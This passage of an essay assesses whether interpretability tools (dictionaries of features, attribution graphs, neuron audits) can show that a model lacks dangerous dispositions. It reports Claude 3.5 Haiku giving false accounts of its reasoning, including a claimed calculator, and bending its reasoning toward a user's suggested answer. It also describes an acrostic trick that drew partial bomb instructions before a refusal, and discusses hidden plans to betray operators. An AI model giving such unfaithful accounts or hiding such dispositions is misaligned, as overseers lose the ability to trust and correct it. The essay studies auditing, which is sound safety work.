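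Some of the gaps may matter less than they seem to. A model can refer to New York City by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State, so the dictionary could contain the information without an entry for the city. But the auditor would have to know which combination to look for.

### Results that cooled the enthusiasm

If features are real parts of a model, two attempts to find them should turn up the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and made a dictionary for it. This dictionary contained an Arabic-script feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script feature from the first model. They took this as a sign that features are not specific to individual models.

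Dictionaries that match on one clear concept can still differ elsewhere. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, a co-author of the essay arguing that AI is easy to control, tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. For one part of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30 percent of features appeared in both dictionaries. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had more features in common across runs than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

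The size of a dictionary also changes how it divides up concepts. A single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. These dictionaries can be defended as correct descriptions at different levels of detail, which seems reasonable for exploring a model. This variation is more awkward for Olah's plan, because when the features depend on the starting weights and the size of the dictionary, an auditor has no natural point at which everything has been checked.

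Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers, so that the networks had learned nothing. They then trained autoencoders on these networks, had a language model label a sample of the features, and tested whether the labels predicted when the features were active. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially among the larger ones.

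The likely explanation is that language itself is sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Even a random network passes along some trace of each word, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one word and a labeller can describe it correctly. In a control that removed this sparsity, Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random code each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

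Their result is stronger evidence against the labelling score than against the features. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. The random networks also cannot explain the steering results, such as the model describing itself as a bridge. But researchers can no longer cite a high average labelling score as proof that they have found what a model computes.

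In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders are useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new kinds. They had expected a detector that used a few readable sparse autoencoder features to transfer better than an ordinary linear probe, which may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The ordinary probes did better, were nearly perfect, and took much less compute. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

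Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached much the same conclusion. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions in which features ought to help a probe, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Features outperformed the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve on the collection alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to succeed, admit that promising results repeatedly fooled them, and that the gains disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

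### What the defenders can still claim

The best remaining argument for dictionaries is that, unlike probes, they don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues say they would probably not have thought to look for an internal conflict feature in the experiment on forgetting. They also compared features with simple probes built from the same handful of examples. They could not interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them, and adding a probe's direction to the activations usually failed to steer the model as expected. The DeepMind and MIT results concern concepts that people could already name and illustrate, and Kantamneni and Engels accept that features might be useful for other tasks.

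*Scaling Monosemanticity* supports this argument with a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside it for black pieces and white pieces, but Nanda and colleagues later showed that it represents the current player's pieces and the opponent's. A method that starts without assumptions would not have made this mistake. However, *Scaling Monosemanticity* also cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi. According to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of the 180 board-state features in this kind of network. This weakens the argument, because avoiding the wrong concept helps only if the method then finds the right one.

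Potts (2025) of Stanford University gives a broader defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Like Goodfire, he thinks the field's prospects compare well with those of biology, and he considers it rash to write off a field when so many unfashionable ones have later succeeded. He concedes that he knew of no case in which interpretability had made the decisive contribution to safety, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on extensive adversarial testing. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, since he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

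*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth design was an exception, and artificial data may be an unfair test of a method built for language. But the 71 percent is close to the 65 percent that Templeton and colleagues reported, and explained variance is evidently a poor measure of how many true features a dictionary contains. Researchers still use autoencoders to audit and explore models, while others have moved on to transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, or returned to studying single neurons.

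### What a missing entry is worth

The unexplained variance is a serious problem for anyone using a dictionary against the absence claim, and explaining a higher percentage would not necessarily solve it. Explained variance is an average over tokens. If a state inside the model occurs on one token in ten million and the dictionary reconstructs none of it, the average falls by only about one part in ten million, assuming the activations on that token are of ordinary size. A dictionary that explained 99.99 percent of the variance could therefore entirely miss a state that arises only when the model has a real chance to escape its operators' control.

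The frequency rule supports the same conclusion. Concepts are likely to have entries if they are common in the autoencoder's training text, and a catastrophic disposition might involve circumstances that never occur there. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on ordinary text that included none of the user-assistant conversations Claude is built for.

Scaling Monosemanticity offers a partial answer. It describes a feature for security holes that responds both to discussions of the subject and to actual insecure code, so a feature learned from people's writing about betrayal might also respond when the model itself is about to betray someone. People write about betrayal often, so researchers could find such a feature even if the model would betray someone only in rare circumstances. This works only if the model uses the same feature for its own plans as for the plans of characters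 in a story, and nobody has shown that it does. In the experiment on forgetting, the feature active before the false answer was one for dilemmas.

In the earlier example, suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain bad disposition, and that a dictionary would contain an unmistakable feature for it 60 percent of the time, as with the London boroughs. Finding no such feature lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the rate is 8 percent, as in the artificial test, the probability falls only to about 19 percent. For a disposition tied to circumstances absent from the text, the rate may be close to zero, and then the feature's absence is almost no evidence. Finding a feature is more informative, since steering can confirm that the model has a direction that works like the concept, though a harmless model might have the same feature.

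## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features shows which concepts a model represents, but not how it gets from one concept to the next. Suppose features for Dallas, Texas and Austin are all active while a model answers a question about state capitals. The dictionary doesn't show whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised the answer.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing these connections, which researchers call circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

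### Imitating the neurons

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates how much to take from every earlier token, and these proportions make up the attention pattern. The second part contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, a transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the input to the neurons in layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

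a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted output of the neurons in layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training loss is the same kind used for a sparse autoencoder, with the squared error between ŷ^ℓ and the true output summed over all layers.

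Models often carry the same signal through many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that if each layer has its own transcoder, each one tends to rediscover the same feature. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which is easier to read but can remove steps that the real model takes. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other, which the cross-layer version doesn't show.

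### From a replacement model to a graph

Researchers can now run the model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the neurons' output in every layer, a setup that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. They tested it on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate the score. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had 30 million features and left a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

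The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected copy for each prompt. They run the real model, record how far the transcoder's predictions are from the true values, and add the differences back as fixed error terms. They also take the attention pattern and the divisors used to rescale activations from the real run and keep them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the real model. This match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

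Because attention is frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Feature s contributes

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

to feature t, where a_s is the strength of feature s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection, including routes through the frozen attention. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error term contributes −1. The total is 4. If the threshold is 3, the "say Austin" feature is active, but it would be inactive without either of the other two features.

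An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, token, error term and likely output, and an edge for every contribution one node makes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers multiply the relative strengths of the edges along each path to the output, then estimate each node's influence by adding up the products for all the paths through it. They keep the nodes that account for most of the total influence. Pruning typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of what the graph explains.

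### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the graph and sorted related ones into groups by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. These and the Texas features then activate features for saying "Austin". A direct edge also runs from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route through Texas.

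The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They had fixed the feature groups and labels beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

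Next, they asked the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. They returned to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

For this prompt, researchers largely explained why Haiku said "Austin" and not "Sacramento", which is the kind of explanation Byrnes thought might take decades. They could also change the answer by changing the intermediate step. This is better evidence against the descriptive claim than a list of features would be.

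The interventions are a limited test of the graph, because the researchers hold activations at chosen values over a range of layers, and within that range a feature has to respond as the graph predicts. Only effects after that range, including the model's final answer, test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the final answer the most important check. The researchers usually had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength, because setting them to zero did too little, and they picked the range of layers with the largest effect. The experiments therefore support the direction of each effect better than its size. In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of switching the first off.

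### Rhymes chosen in advance

The researchers also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose each word as it came and look for a rhyme only at the end.

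When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the next line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green". The same changes at any other token had no effect. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme by helping to produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the next line with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time.

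Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen later studied rhyme planning using two conditions that could disprove the claim that a model plans ahead. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the features must predict the planned word before the model writes it, and they must have a causal effect on it.

Yudkowsky asked whether a model is planning to kill people, and these experiments show that researchers can find at least one kind of plan inside a commercial model. The plan covers a single line of verse, and the model carries it out a few tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. For the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had no plan or their transcoder lacked the features to show one. An auditor looking for a more dangerous plan would face the same uncertainty.

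### Explanations that do not match the computation

Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph shows a different method. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which kept the right tens digit and had the ones digit of 9 + 9. (Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, so the neat result for 98 may be partly luck.)

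Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately. Its false explanation doesn't require any intention to mislead, but it does show that asking a model how it reached an answer is unreliable.

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought, and developers would like to use this text to monitor them. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation.

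In the last example, a user asked Haiku to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this by dividing 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. When they did the same with the square root, Haiku still gave the right result.

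Changing the suggested answer, a black-box test, would have exposed the false reasoning without tracing. The graph also showed how the model produced the false step. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and they say their experiments do not simulate harder audits in which nobody knows what to look for. They also cannot rule out a hidden calculation in the calculator example, because the graph is incomplete.

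### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present mainly these successes, and they say that even in these cases their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Haiku, so the success rate in ordinary use is unknown.

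Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for one prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. Lindsey and colleagues are a little more optimistic about cases where the method works. They say a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. At two hours each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about ten working years. Each graph also explains only one output token, so a long answer could need hundreds of graphs.

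Frozen attention causes many of the failures. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and later the model has to complete "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. Similarly, the graph for the cosine problem doesn't explain why Haiku used the user's suggested answer.

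Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers because these features are off. To see this, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed that Batkin played chess.

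Another example is a problem for the lab leaders who expect to catch a dangerous thought before a model acts on it. The researchers asked Haiku to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote "BOMB" and gave some instructions before it refused to continue. The graph suggests that separate paths supplied the letters and that the model did not represent the whole word until it had written it. An auditor who checked for a bomb-related feature beforehand would have found little cause for concern. The example shows that a model can produce harmful output without first representing a harmful idea, although this was a user's trick, and a model that was planning something itself would need to represent the plan.

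Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating the method's readiness for safety audits. They say a clean result should prompt only "a very modest update" against the view that a model is dangerous. A rough calculation supports this. If an auditor starts with a 20 percent estimate that a model has some bad disposition, and the method catches a quarter of such dispositions, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 16 percent. The method would probably catch less than a quarter of the dispositions that nobody suspects.

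### Later tools

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode then published a review on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. They reported that several groups had rebuilt the method and that people had made over 7,000 graphs on the site. The two-step route from Dallas to Austin also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to Haiku or to Anthropic's software. The researchers also reported that error terms still often prevented them from tracing the important circuits.

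Attention has been harder to trace. In principle, researchers can explain why one token attends to another by attributing the attention to pairs of features, one at each token. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a single pair of tokens could involve about 55,000 feature pairs. According to the joint review, an extension accounts for attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images as well as text, still freezes attention and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

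Other work aims to reduce the labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a way to group related features automatically, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand because no automated method they tried was good enough. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs at larger scale. These tools should reduce the hours per prompt, but they do not appear to have produced updated versions of the 50 percent, one-quarter or few-hours figures for a commercial model. The published evidence on how often tracing succeeds in such a model therefore still dates mostly from March 2025.

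### From one prompt to others

Even a fully accurate graph of one prompt gives little information about prompts that nobody has tried. For example, if a program computes x + 100·ReLU(z − 5), with x = 2 and z = 1, the output is 2, and a perfect trace would attribute all of it to x. The trace would not show that setting z to 6 adds 100. Similarly, an attribution graph contains only the features that were active on its prompt, connected through the attention pattern from that prompt. A catastrophic disposition that needs unusual circumstances would therefore be missing from graphs of ordinary prompts. The joint review calls attribution graphs "execution traces" and contrasts them with general algorithms. They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

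An account generalises only if its features do the same job on other prompts, and some features do. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998.

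Other features are much narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. An auditor who learned to recognise one feature for an intention to deceive might therefore miss the same intention in a different context.

The connections would also have to be the same from prompt to prompt. Part of each connection is fixed because the transcoder's weights don't change, and Ameisen and colleagues studied these weights directly. For two-digit addition, they could check every feature on all 10,000 possible problems, and most of the connections made sense. When they had only example texts to go on, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. A complete check like the one for addition isn't possible for deception, because nobody can list every situation in which a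 model might deceive someone.

Outside small domains, many of the weights are meaningless. Millions of features share the same activations, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. To filter out this interference, the researchers multiply the weight between features s and t by E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t], where E is the average over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together in the sample, the product is zero and the connection disappears. This makes the remaining connections much easier to understand, but it also removes any connection that matters only in circumstances missing from the sample. For example, a mechanism that led a model to betray its operators when it had a real chance of success could be indistinguishable from interference.

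Finally, the transcoder would have to imitate the model accurately on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's. They asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

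## The 2026 claim that single neurons are already readable

The errors in an attribution graph come from the transcoder, which only imitates the model's neurons. Researchers accepted an imitation because they believed the neurons were too muddled to study. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that they were wrong and can study the neurons directly.

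Cammarata had helped spread the belief as a co-author, with Olah, of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that offered superposition as the reason single neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that used language models to explain neurons, but it succeeded with very few. He now works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The company gains if people think neural networks are legible, which is a reason to want outside checks. On the other hand, Cammarata is contradicting his own best-known work, and other researchers can download the language models he writes about.

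### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, and early interpretability researchers tried to reverse-engineer it neuron by neuron. One of its neurons was active on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took this as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily.

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that activate this neuron before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. He decided it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

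People can find something in common between almost any set of pictures once they have seen them, so the story alone proves little. The pool table is better evidence, because "V shape" predicts that the neuron will respond to it and "cats and cars" does not. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that dogs, cars and other objects share. He later softened the example. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature underlying both. The rest of the network therefore still needs other neurons to distinguish between them.

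*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there to retrieve later. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the feature there. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever published a second circuit of the same shape. This removes the original example of superposition in a real network, but superposition remains possible in principle, since three features can share two neurons without loss if they never occur together.

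His strongest evidence comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no readable neurons. If superposition were to blame, the cause would be a shortage of neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He says 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular cars. The small networks were short of neurons, but their neurons represented broader categories rather than the unrelated mixtures that superposition predicts.

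This is a good experiment, but the network it tests only classifies images. A language model has to represent much of what people write about, so it could be under much more pressure to overlap its concepts.

### Related offshoots

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things related to what it first detected, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it a mixture. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, he saw them spread to related things in the same way.

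In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses also contained words with "pr", and the Bengali fitted too once he translated it.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, illustrates the idea with an invented neuron in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and cigarette-wrapping machines, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. Ball is enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

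For an auditor, offshoots are much less troublesome than superposition. A neuron's main job gives some idea of where to look for related minor ones, whereas under superposition knowing one job would reveal almost nothing about the rest. But Cammarata means that the jobs are related in the network's processing, and people may not recognise the relation. He and others had studied the cat-and-car neuron for years before he saw the V. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's worry that a network's concepts would be too alien to translate, since people could understand the V once he had noticed it.

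### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The essay's most widely repeated figures come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

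He counts poles because a neuron in these models can produce large positive or large negative numbers. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. So g acts as a gate that opens or closes the neuron, and u decides the sign. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. These activations push the rest of the network in opposite directions, so the positive and negative poles can have different functions.

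People compare the 90 percent with a figure from Cammarata's OpenAI project, which in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied a different model, GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. It also counted neurons, while the 90 percent refers to poles. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole. Most importantly, the figures measure different things. In 2023 a language model wrote an explanation for each neuron, and the explanation passed only if it predicted the neuron's activations well. The 2026 audits check whether a pole has one main job. A neuron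 could easily have one main job and still behave in ways that nobody can predict from a short explanation.

Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. He estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent, and neither can the newer model. The rise must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, and the comparison can't separate them.

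IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata partly agrees about the figures. In a footnote he says they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He also found that an auditing tool had wrongly assigned unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron, because the tool used only the text before each token and the neuron was often active where the next word was "boat". In small samples he examined more closely,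 counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 percent. He would have left out a single score, but early readers felt lost without one.

His main reply to critics of the threshold is that why things share a neuron matters more than exactly how many do. This is fair if a stricter auditor would only move some poles from "one job" to "two related jobs". It fails if "related" is stretched to cover mixtures that earlier researchers would have attributed to superposition. More counting can't settle which is the case, but requiring the descriptions to make predictions can help.

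### Four tests on a Qwen model

On 10 November Goodfire published a companion paper with more formal tests, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each run of the model to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Most of the neurons' influence evidently comes from their strong activations, roughly the most positive 3 percent and the most negative 3 percent. This makes neurons easier to describe, because strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones.

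A small average rise in loss can hide large damage on a few tokens. If the original loss was 2, a rise of 2.9 percent adds 0.058, which would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent if the damage were spread evenly. The average would be the same if the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100 and did not change on the rest, but the correct token would then be about 330 times less likely in that one case. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning by putting back what they call double-negative activations, where g and u are both negative and their product is positive but usually small. At least some of the omitted numbers therefore seem to matter for harder tasks. Sparse activation can also involve many neurons. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 405B, 7.8 percent would be more than 500,000 neurons for every token.

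In the next test, AI research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. A second model, the judge, read the description and a passage of text, then predicted whether the neuron would be active on that passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy alternative, so a description that is much too broad could pass, like the label "stop" that Gao and colleagues describe, because few random passages contain the word. Labels for Heap and colleagues' random networks did well on a similar test. Accuracy of 95 percent is also less useful when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, a judge with the same error rate in both directions will raise about 50 false alarms for each passage it correctly identifies.

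The simulation test is harder to pass. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then had the judge estimate from the description alone how strongly the neuron would have been active on each token. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations recovered 73 percent of the damage, measured against the most that could be recovered. In symbols, the score is

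R = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_ceiling),

where each L is the model's loss in one condition, and L_ceiling is the loss after the best recovery possible. For example, suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the ceiling is 2.02. If the simulated neuron brings the loss down to about 2.04, R is 73 percent, although only 58 percent of the full damage has gone.

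This test measures whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to the model, and a vague or wrong description would do badly. But it covers only one neuron at a time, and only its strong activations. The errors might add up if researchers replaced many neurons at once. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model agreed with the original only half the time, and written descriptions might not do better.

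In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write text that would activate each neuron. Their text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions hold beyond the text researchers had collected. But because the descriptions guided the agents' search, the test gives no information about triggers the descriptions leave out.

Tigges and colleagues also asked why a neuron with several meanings doesn't disrupt the rest of the network. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, and the rest had only a few. This method improves on checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, since two unlike texts may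 lead the network to do the same thing. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning they have unrelated functions. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

Research from outside Goodfire supports some of this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which first appeared in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly between neurons. Their result supports the claim that researchers may not need a dictionary to get short explanations, but it doesn't test Cammarata's theory of why neurons mean what they do.

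### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

The warmest reactions came from people at OpenAI. One of them, posting as roon, expected the essay to be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul's summary that most of the enthusiasts were not interpretability researchers, while the researchers, including Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's features, thought the essay was fine.

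Nanda's second objection would apply even if every neuron had only one meaning. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. Suppose one neuron responds to a certain date and another to requests for computer code, and each adds 2 to a third neuron that makes the model write a security hole. If the third neuron needs at least 3 to become active, the first two can activate it only together. An auditor could describe both correctly and find them harmless, because the disposition to write security holes depends on their combination.

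Cammarata's method could still help here, because the auditor could start from the neuron for security holes and see what activates it. The case is much harder if no single neuron represents the harmful act, as when Haiku spelled "BOMB" one letter at a time. Cammarata has conceded that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

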